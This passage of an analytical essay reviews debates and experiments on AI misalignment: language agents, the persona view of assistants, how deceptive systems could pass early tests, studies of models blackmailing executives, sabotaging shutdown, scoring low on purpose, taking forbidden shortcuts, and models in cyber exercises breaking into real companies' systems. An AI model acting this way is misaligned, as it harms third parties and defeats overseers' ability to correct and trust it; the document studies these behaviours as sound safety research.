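Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents largely avoid both problems. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are all language agents. The program records what each resident observes and uses the model to pick out the important memories and plan the resident's next day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day trying to win votes.

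People can tell an agent that plans with a language model to put red Lego bricks on top of blue ones, instead of designing a reward for stacking them. The model interprets this instruction to exclude turning a brick over. People can also tell the agent that keys are only for opening chests. Since the agent writes its plans in English, people or simpler AI systems can read them and intervene.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents should reduce estimates of the risk by roughly a factor of ten. They illustrate this with Carlsmith's last four premises, which give a risk of about 10% if people build advanced AI at all:

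| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | With large reductions | With smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Overall risk | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

All the reductions assume that an agent pursues the goal someone wrote down for it. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that this assumption is wrong, and that Carlsmith's figures apply if it is. Then even with the large reductions elsewhere, the overall risk is about 1%, twenty times the figure in the table.

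Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the possibility that a future model might develop its own goals and plan a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly served those goals. They think this would be difficult, because the model does not know that its answers control an agent, and it could pursue a long-term plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. This describes Smallville fairly, but it fits current systems less well, since developers now train models specifically to work as agents, and the models usually know that they are doing so.

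Models also learn to follow instructions through training, which can go wrong in the same ways as other training. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but it also explained how to steal without getting caught. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves cite this as misgeneralisation. With written goals, developers don't need to turn every task into a mathematical reward, but they still need a way to train the model that interprets those goals.

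### Understanding values and having them

Thorstad tested Russell's cancer example on GPT-4o, a language model that was already behind the best available. When told to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, the model proposed sensible strategies. Thorstad then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, on the grounds that the purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering.

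MIRI responds to such evidence by arguing that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values. Teaching a tiger not to eat people doesn't make it care about them. The tiger learns which behaviour leads to which result, and it might still attack when hungry. A cleverer tiger might work out that killing the trainer would remove the threat of the whip.

GPT-4o's answer shows that the model understood what people want from a cure for cancer. It is weaker evidence about what a much more powerful system would do if it could run the trials. Still, understanding an instruction makes a machine safer in one respect, because its developers no longer have to list everything that should not happen.

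MIRI agrees with part of this. It thinks developers cannot cause a disaster by giving a superintelligence a carelessly chosen goal, because they cannot yet give it any particular goal. It worries mainly about a system that understands its instructions but pursues a different goal. Thorstad, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have a good reply to Russell's example, but it does not remove that worry.

### Models that play characters

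A language model may not have a single goal of its own. Scott Alexander's *Janus' Simulators* (2023) explains an argument that a pseudonymous researcher, Janus, made in September 2022. Researchers had spent years debating which design of AI would be safest, and Janus thought that language models such as GPT-3 fitted none of the designs. A model trained to predict text can continue a story in which a detective wants to catch a thief and the thief wants to escape, without having either goal itself. Janus called such a model a simulator. In this view, goals belong to the characters it simulates, who may disappear when the scene ends.

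Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply a similar idea to AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They describe training in two stages. During pre-training, a model learns to predict a vast amount of text, and so learns to portray all sorts of people, fictional characters and machines. Post-training then rewards it for good answers in conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant. They suggest that post-training mostly refines a character the model could already portray.

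Their suggestion explains some puzzling experiments. When researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, the models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, though the code mentioned neither. A person who secretly puts security flaws in someone else's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made the Assistant a more malicious character. This wider change did not occur when the user explicitly asked for insecure code during training. Marks and colleagues compare this case to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which does not teach the child to be a bully.

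Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that could increase or suppress this malicious behaviour. The same pattern appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports similar patterns that control other character traits, though the company still describes shaping a model's character as "more of an art than a science".

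Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued it with a goal of making paperclips, as in Bostrom's example. They find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's training rewarded this goal. The model probably picked it up from stories about dangerous AI. Tice and colleagues tested this kind of influence by changing how often descriptions of good and bad AI behaviour appeared in the training text. The resulting assistants behaved worse when the text contained more descriptions of bad behaviour and better when it contained more descriptions of good behaviour.

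These results are good evidence against treating the goals of language models as random draws. They are less reassuring about safety, because the characters a model can take on include the villains people have written about, and a narrow mistake in training can bring out a character that is harmful in many other ways.

### Whether there is anything behind the character

If the Assistant's goals explained everything that an assistant did, developers could concentrate on giving that one character good intentions. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether this is so. They describe three possibilities:

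- The model is like an operating system, which runs the character but has no aims of its own.
- The model is like an alien actor wearing a mask, which plays the Assistant for reasons of its own and could stop. (Researchers often draw this actor as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction.)
- The model has a simple mechanism for switching between characters, and the switching itself serves some purpose.

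Training could also produce a model that conceals what it knows even though none of the characters it portrays lies. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers reward it for answering questions well, but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as Alice except when someone mentions those Olympics, and then to answer as Bob, who can truthfully say he knows nothing about them.

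Marks and colleagues looked for signs of preferences outside the Assistant's own speech. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to toss a coin. Heads meant the model would solve an easy problem about dice, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water supply. They then had the model continue the user's message, including the result of the toss. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model split roughly evenly between the two outcomes across many versions of the test.

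This rules out the simplest version of the operating-system view, in which a model after post-training still does nothing except predict text. It does not show an alien actor, because the preference that appeared was the Assistant's own and may have carried over into the rest of the model's writing. In other tests without the usual conversation format, the model's output looked much like that of a model without post-training. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats without that format, it produced part of a computer file.

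A character that a model plays can be an agent, so a system can be dangerous even without a hidden actor behind the character. MIRI counts a system as goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term result, whether or not it has anything like human desires. Stockfish, a chess program, has no feelings about winning, but it changes its plans whenever an opponent gets in the way. MIRI expects developers to produce the same persistence in general-purpose systems, since customers want them to complete long and difficult tasks. An Assistant that could run a company for a year would need to keep pursuing its aims despite many obstacles, which might include people.

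Marks and colleagues also say the Assistant can have goals. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to maximise profits in a simulated business, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. They warn that a character that believed people had mistreated it might resent them and sabotage their work. The persona account therefore still allows for systems with goals, and mainly changes which goals seem likely.

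### Passing early tests

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control. They argue that people would weed out badly misaligned systems while adopting the technology, however those systems were trained. Suppose a robot is told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it. On this view, a system has to do well at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a machine that took instructions too literally would be stopped before it could turn the world into paperclips.

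Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some methods are especially prone to error, such as rewarding a system for a single measure of success over a long period. In one boat-racing game, a system trained this way circled the same few targets to collect points and never finished the race. They think a system like this would be more useless than dangerous in the real world.

This is a strong argument against Russell's cancer researcher, which would surely have done something alarming before anyone gave it access to the whole population. It is weaker against a system that knows when people are testing it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence with the wrong goals to avoid anything that might make people suspicious, at least until it had secretly copied itself somewhere they could not reach. MIRI notes that even fairly unintelligent people can act nicely until they have a chance to seize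 power.

Suppose that of 100 systems, 90 misbehave openly, 9 have good goals, and 1 has bad goals but waits to act on them. If early tests remove all 90, the proportion with good goals rises from 9% to 90%. But the proportion that are waiting also rises, from 1% to 10%, and people now trust them.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers already test for it, and they can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help, so better AI improves detection as well as deception. MIRI is much more pessimistic. The first systems that try to deceive their developers will probably be bad at it, and MIRI fears that people will conclude that the problem is minor. If developers then reject every system that shows signs of dangerous thinking, they may select systems that hide the signs.

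In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith separates the claim that superintelligent agents might become able to disempower humanity from the claim that they might be motivated to do it. This debate tends to mix the two. People who reject the first claim can still agree that, if it were true, everyone would be relying on the motives of AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about testing depends partly on rejecting the first claim, since a system that fails a test is harmless only if people can still switch it off.

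### What experiments could settle

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help find out whether it is. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

Research of this kind can address several of the disagreements about training. Researchers can test Thorstad's prediction by training larger systems in more varied settings and checking whether those systems still learn the wrong goals. They can continue to vary the stories about AI in a model's training text. They could also measure how well developers detect deception by giving a model a hidden goal and asking a separate team to find it.

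The persona account also makes predictions that could fail. Programs have learned to play superhuman chess and Go without any human examples, so an AI system can learn to pursue a goal without imitating anyone. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer post-training could give language models more opportunity to do the same, especially if the models work with unfamiliar material such as data from industrial sensors. Post-training expanded considerably during 2025, but they did not find that the Assistant's character became a worse guide to the models' behaviour. If it became a worse guide in later models, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view that these systems will end up with strange goals of their own.

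It is much harder to test what a superintelligence would do when it could take over. MIRI compares ordinary safety tests to giving someone power in a board game while they know you are watching, which reveals little about how they would use real power. It thinks that people might in principle develop a theory connecting a system's behaviour in training with its behaviour once it could take over, but that they could fully test it only once, at the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn by gradually giving systems responsibility and correcting their failures. They would therefore be far more reassured than MIRI by years of good behaviour from weaker systems.

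## Self-preservation and power-seeking in tests and incidents

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly seen language models resist shutdown or replacement in tests. This looks like what Bostrom predicted, but similar behaviour can have very different causes. Suppose a model is halfway through a set of maths problems when a message warns that its computer is about to shut down, and the model interferes with the shutdown. There are at least four possible explanations, and each suggests a different test:

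- An instrumental reason: the model is trying to finish the problems, and it can't do that if it is off. In that case it should stop resisting if staying on no longer helps it finish.
- Imitation: the model learned from stories that AI systems fight back when people try to turn them off. Changing the stories or the character it plays should then change its behaviour, even if it has just as much to gain from staying on.
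- Obedience to the task as worded: the user asked for answers, so the model treats the shutdown as an obstacle that the user wants it to get past. A clear statement that shutdown takes priority should end the resistance.
- A value placed on survival itself: the model wants to keep running whether or not there are problems left to solve. It should resist even after it has finished them.

Only an instrumental reason would directly support Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. The explanations can overlap, since a model might imitate a fictional robot that has an instrumental reason to stay switched on.

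### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive who planned to replace the model was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases, as Palat reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

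The researchers also tried to remove any conflict between the model's goals and the company's. They gave the model no explicit goal, and the emails said its replacement would have the same priorities and perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. An agent that cared only about the company's aims should have welcomed the replacement, so a purely instrumental explanation does not easily account for the result. But some models doubted that the new system had the same priorities, which would give them an instrumental reason to resist it. Others asserted that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

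In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the company had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour in training. They concluded that the main problem was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, almost all of which consisted of ordinary conversations where the model had no tools to act with. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems usually do in such stories.

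Two of their results support this. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A different name does not change what the model could gain by sabotage, so an instrumental reason alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. This result is weaker evidence for imitation, because the same training could have led the model to give more weight to ethics or less to survival.

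According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's test. The score shows little about the motives of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained both on scenarios very similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike its training.

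### Resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave AI models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when it had been instructed in advance to allow the shutdown.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which researchers changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times:

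| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes only after the model has finished | 100% |

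The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to submit the answers early, so the 7% figure does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

These results favour the explanation that the model was obeying the task as worded. Its written reasoning supports this too. In 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, that reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. In the last two versions, the model accepted its own deletion, and accepted shutdown once it had nothing left to do, which is evidence against a strong desire to survive. However, it may not have treated the threat as real, and Google DeepMind does not rule out a mild preference for staying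 on.

Clearer instructions did not reduce shutdown resistance in every model. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* describes a follow-up in which Palisade told models in one prompt that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Stricter prompts mostly reduced resistance, but Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade concluded that neither unclear instructions nor a survival drive could fully explain the resistance. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own version of the experiment, they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts, so small differences in wording greatly affect the results. This makes the experiment a poor way to detect a weak preference for survival.

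In an online discussion of Google DeepMind's results, a critic argued that they were consistent with instrumental convergence, since a model could recognise that avoiding shutdown would help it finish the task but give more weight to an explicit order. Another participant replied that this was only a narrow form of instrumental convergence, tied to one task, and that the experiment gave no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The critic thought the narrow form was dangerous enough, because if almost every task gives a model a new reason to avoid shutdown, it will keep avoiding shutdown even without lasting goals of its own.

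They disagree mainly about how far instructions can control such reasoning. If a model takes its goals from the prompt, its developers can also use the prompt to set limits that take priority. The critic expects these instructions to become less reliable as developers train models on longer tasks. In either case, a model that adopts whatever goal the user gives it differs from the agent in the single-agent model, because that agent has final goals of its own.

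Unclear instructions can also lead a model to fail a test deliberately, which can look like another kind of self-preservation. Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh, in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026), gave models an arithmetic test and a document about the consequences. According to the document, developers would not deploy any model that scored above 50% and would instead train it to forget some of its abilities. DeepSeek R1 could get nearly every question right, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its written reasoning suggested that it was trying to be helpful. According to the prompt, the user wanted to find out whether the model was ready for use, and the model inferred that the user hoped for a low score.

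When the researchers made the user's intention clearer, this rate fell to 6.5% in one version and 4.2% in another. In o3, it fell from 31.6% to zero. A high score still had the same consequences for the model, so Kroiz and Singh conclude that these consequences weren't enough to make either model fail on purpose. They also warn against scenarios that supply both a bad action and a reason for taking it, because the model may just be following a hint.

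### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Threats of deletion are rare in real use, so *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested models on seven more ordinary tasks, such as keeping an online service running when its budget was about to run out. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking money from another team without approval. The shortcut would usually help, but the rules usually forbade it. Some shortcuts involved gaining resources or avoiding a shutdown.

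Ten models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so in about 17% of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. The researchers also changed one feature of the tasks at a time:

| Change | Effect on the rate of shortcuts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Make the official procedure impossible to complete | +15.7 |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
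| Make the rules vague | +4.8 |
| Make a permitted shortcut useless for the task | −7.6 |
| Say that success is critical | 0.0 |
| Add existential stakes to a critical task | −0.5 |

The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is good evidence that the model took shortcuts for an instrumental reason, because it had permission in both cases. In most of the cases examined, the model tried the official procedure first and then connected the shortcut to its task. When one official procedure failed, for example, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits to keep a service running. GPT-5.5 faced the same problem, reported that it was short of credits and left the task unfinished.

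Even when only a forbidden shortcut would work, models took it in just 37 of 210 runs. The shortcut was also a means to an assigned task. To support Bostrom's thesis more fully, researchers would have to show that models with many different final goals pursue the same means. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that any model was planning against its users' interests.

In a much larger study, *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested how far an agent's incentives explain such behaviour. They placed 23 models in 11 scenarios and varied 12 features of the situation. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent with instrumental goals. These included a threat to the model's continued operation and whether people were watching it. The other six included the date and explicit instructions to avoid misbehaviour.

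Over more than 600,000 runs, each group of features explained roughly half of the changes in the models' behaviour. UK AISI, the government institute that ran the study, warns in its summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, that a different choice of features might have given a different split. Giving a model an explicit goal and suggesting that people's aims conflicted with the model's each increased unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5.

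The strategic features did not matter more overall in more capable models, although these models may have been more sensitive to conflicting goals. This result only partly fits an agent that responds to incentives. UK AISI also points out that mentioning a conflict might simply make a harmful option more noticeable.

### Does more training make this more common?

If instrumental reasoning helps a system succeed, rewarding success might make that reasoning more common. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. In the final stage, a program checked the model's answers to tasks such as maths and programming and rewarded correct ones.

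The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 scenarios. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained instrumental reasoning, for instance about avoiding shutdown or hiding bad behaviour. The rate was 25.0% after the model had trained on example answers and 38.2% after it had trained on pairs of answers with one marked as better. It peaked at 46.1% early in the final stage, then fell to 11.8% by the end.

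The fall is more reliable than the peak. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of responses at the peak, but on 88% at the end. The test measured only what the model wrote, and the model might act differently with real tools. The final stage rewarded correct answers to self-contained problems, which a model can solve without protecting itself or gathering resources. Rewarding success on projects that last for weeks could have a different effect.

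### Looking for a desire to survive

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models favour themselves by asking a model to decide whether a new system should replace one already in use. The model is the existing system in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. A model that applied the same standard to both would make the same decision in either role.

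Many models instead favoured whichever system's role they were given. They tended to reject a slightly better replacement when they were the existing system, but most favoured taking over with any advantage at all when they were the replacement. This bias faded as the performance gap grew. A neutral control helped separate it from reasonable caution about replacing a working system. The paper interprets the bias as opportunistic instrumental convergence, but imitation of people could also produce it, since people often favour their own side in close decisions.

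Models sometimes protect each other as well. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism after positive interactions with it. Fortune (2026) reports that their prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. A Google DeepMind team had found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves without such language. A simple desire for its own survival cannot explain this behaviour, because protecting another system does not keep a model running. The researchers suggested to Fortune that the models might be copying the way people protect others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents.

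A model's stated reasons for avoiding shutdown are a poor guide to whether it values survival for its own sake. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving. When shutdown came up, these models still gave instrumental arguments against it, namely that it would destroy working relationships and leave work unfinished.

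Prompts can also make models appear more self-preserving. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that models under threat could become more willing to take harmful actions when a prompt stressed their value to society, the importance of the task or long-term benefits. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no such effect when they raised the stakes of ordinary work. The results may differ because the models in *Survive at All Costs* already faced a threat to their survival, and the added text gave them a reason to resist it.

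*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of self-preservation. None of the studies gave strong reason to think that models would behave the same way in real use. Uuk and colleagues note that stronger evidence may be impossible to gather responsibly, because the most realistic test of a dangerous action would be to let a model carry it out.

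### Attacks on real systems

In 2026, some models did carry out such actions, by accident. Anthropic was using exercises from an outside company in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a secret. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic describes four incidents in its September 2026 assessment:

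- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost access to its target partway through the exercise, when the target machine shut down automatically. It then broke into unrelated systems, and stopped after it recognised the name of a real company.
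- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, then downloaded and altered the company's user records.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work, and it later broke into an outside system.

Other incidents occurred around the same time. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

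Anthropic initially attributed its incidents to a false belief, because the models had often written that the internet was simulated. In September, Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Its researchers had shown the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that allowed it to continue.

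The researchers then restarted the models from points in the original records, with small changes. When they gave Mythos 5 stronger signs that its target was real, it became far more likely to say so, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its plan to publish the software only when a message stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder about the limits of the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

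Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In the replays, it acted against the company's website 69% of the time, and further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the website forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the user reduced it to zero. This pattern fits a model that followed the task as worded without checking what the task allowed. That explanation fits Mythos 5 less well, because Mythos 5 carried on even when it acknowledged that it might be doing harm.

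Mythos 5 had instrumental reasons for some of its actions. In a small case of resource-seeking, it looked for money to pay for a phone number that it needed to register an account. But it was doing this to complete an assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model had a goal beyond its task, worked with other agents or tried to conceal what it had done. Anthropic's analysis of the Opus 4.6 incident is only preliminary, and the research organisation METR is investigating all four incidents. Mythos 5 was not completely open, though. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers said that the answers would be private, compared with 13% otherwise.

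Some of the models were also willing to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times. When researchers gave the internal research model a way to end the task without a penalty, it always used it within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. An agent whose final goal was to find the secret would have kept looking. These models seem to have kept going because they had no acceptable way to abandon the task. That behaviour is dangerous, but much easier to correct than a lasting goal.

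Newer models did better in simulated versions of the incidents, but not well enough to rule out similar failures. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Both newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that the situation was simulated. The researchers designed the test to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates do not show how often it would occur in ordinary use. In separate tasks that a model could not complete within its permitted environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Good results in such tests are only limited evidence of safety, since Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how recklessly Mythos 5 could behave.

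Anthropic suspects that some of the difference comes from reward hacking, in which a model learns to get rewards by exploiting flaws in its training tasks. In a simulation based on the OpenAI incident, none of the eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit such flaws did so in 38% of runs. Training can therefore make a model more willing to break limits without giving it a desire to survive or gain power.

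## Tools, services and autonomous agents

The models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents could do harm because they could run programs on a network without anyone approving each command. A model with the same abilities and faults that could only print suggestions on a screen would not have broken into anything by itself. The single-agent model assumes that advanced AI will have this freedom to act, but several researchers have argued that advanced AI doesn't need it.

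### Degrees of autonomy

A system's degree of autonomy depends on how much it does between one human decision and the next, and on what its actions can affect:

| System | What it does without approval | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| A chess engine | Chooses every move in a game | The board |
| A chatbot that answers questions | Writes an answer | What the reader believes, and may then do |
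| A coding agent that works for a day | Makes and tests many changes to a program | Files, and any accounts it can use |
| A system that runs a company | Makes almost every decision for months | Money, contracts and staff |

A chess engine has superhuman ability and adjusts its plans to beat its opponent, and nobody approves its moves. It is harmless because its moves affect nothing outside the game. A chatbot may contain far more knowledge than a chess engine and have less autonomy, since a person decides what to do with each answer.

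A system can also act alone without being very intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices in which automated high-speed trading probably played a part. The crash led to new limits on trading, including circuit breakers that halt it automatically.

People can also take autonomy back more easily from some systems than from others. A programmer can close a coding agent at any time, but the owners of a company that has depended on one AI system for years might find it very expensive to switch off.

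### Advanced AI without autonomy

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for less autonomous systems in a 2012 critique of the organisation now called MIRI. Karnofsky distinguished between a "tool" and an "agent". Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool presents the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, leaving the driver free to look at alternatives or ignore the advice. Karnofsky thought that even extremely advanced AI could work this way, and that MIRI had neglected the possibility.

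Yudkowsky replied that people can judge a driving route because they understand what will happen if they follow it, but they might not understand a superintelligent system's plan well enough to notice a disastrous side effect. If a system proposed a new molecule as a medicine, for example, doctors would make the final decision but might have no independent way to predict its effects.

This reply is strongest if the adviser has goals of its own. The pi agent, for example, could recommend whatever would lead people to build more computers. Karnofsky had in mind a program with no such goal. It might give bad advice by mistake, but it would have no reason to steer anyone. So a tool's safety depends on how it produces its advice as well as on who carries the advice out.

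In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler proposed a more detailed alternative called Comprehensive AI Services. A service performs a particular kind of task, such as translation or engineering design, and delivers a limited result using limited time and resources. Drexler argued that a large enough collection of services could do everything people want from a general agent. The collection would include services that develop new services, so it could keep extending its abilities. AI would still speed up AI research, but through many separate tools used by developers rather than one system rewriting itself.

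Suppose a city wants a new hospital. One service could draw up designs, another could estimate their costs, and a third could check them for fire hazards. Officials would choose a design. Each service would finish when it delivered its result, and none would need a lasting goal about hospitals. Limiting each service's task and time also weakens the instrumental reasons that Bostrom describes, because a service with an hour to check a design gains little from a plan to acquire more computers next year.

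Drexler accepted that some services would be agents, as long as their tasks were bounded. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), he applied the idea to language models. Some models would propose plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose among the results. Further systems would then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under review. A human organisation already divides its work in this way, and can pursue large projects without giving any employee complete control. (Whether many services could together behave like one agent is a separate question.)

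In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world but not act in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities. The system would estimate how likely a statement was to be true, and its training would not reward it for pleasing people or causing particular events.

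Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI could help with scientific research and serve as a guardrail for other systems. Before an agent deleted a database, for instance, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the deletion would cause serious harm. If the estimate were above a set threshold, the deletion would not go ahead. The guardrail is meant for a situation in which companies build agents anyway. It depends on accurate estimates for unfamiliar actions, where accuracy is hardest to check.

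It may be hard to keep such a system from becoming part of an agent. Anyone who could ask it which action would best achieve a goal could write a short program to carry out the answer, feed the result back to the system and ask again. Developers already build language agents this way.

### Why developers build agents

Tarsney thinks it is an open question whether very capable systems have to be agents, but expects people to build increasingly agentic ones because systems that carry out complex plans can replace human labour. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the fullest case for expecting this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The "want" in the title refers figuratively to pressures on the people who build and use AI.

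One pressure towards autonomous agents is economic. A tool's user has to read each recommendation, decide whether it is good and carry it out, which takes time and wages. The user also adds less as systems improve. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about chess, where a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. A company that removed the person would then work faster and at lower cost than its rivals, giving them a reason to copy it.

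Gwern also argues that acting helps a system learn. A system that chooses its own actions can look for the data it most needs and try things to see what happens. A model learning to program, for example, can run its code and read the error messages. Even a system that only answers questions will answer better if it can decide which documents to search and which calculations to run. So developers who only want a good adviser still have reasons to train it to act.

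The learning argument is strongest where mistakes do little harm. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by driving, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how quickly companies could put more cars on the road. They expect similar delays wherever a system has to learn from real events and its mistakes can do serious harm.

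### Human control between the extremes

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people will not approve every action. They think that a rule requiring approval usually removes most of the benefit of automation, and that it ends with people approving everything without thought or with a less safe competitor taking the business. But they deny that the alternative is to leave safety to the AI system itself. Engineers have many methods in between:

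- Auditors can test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring can alert a person when behaviour departs from what the operators expect.
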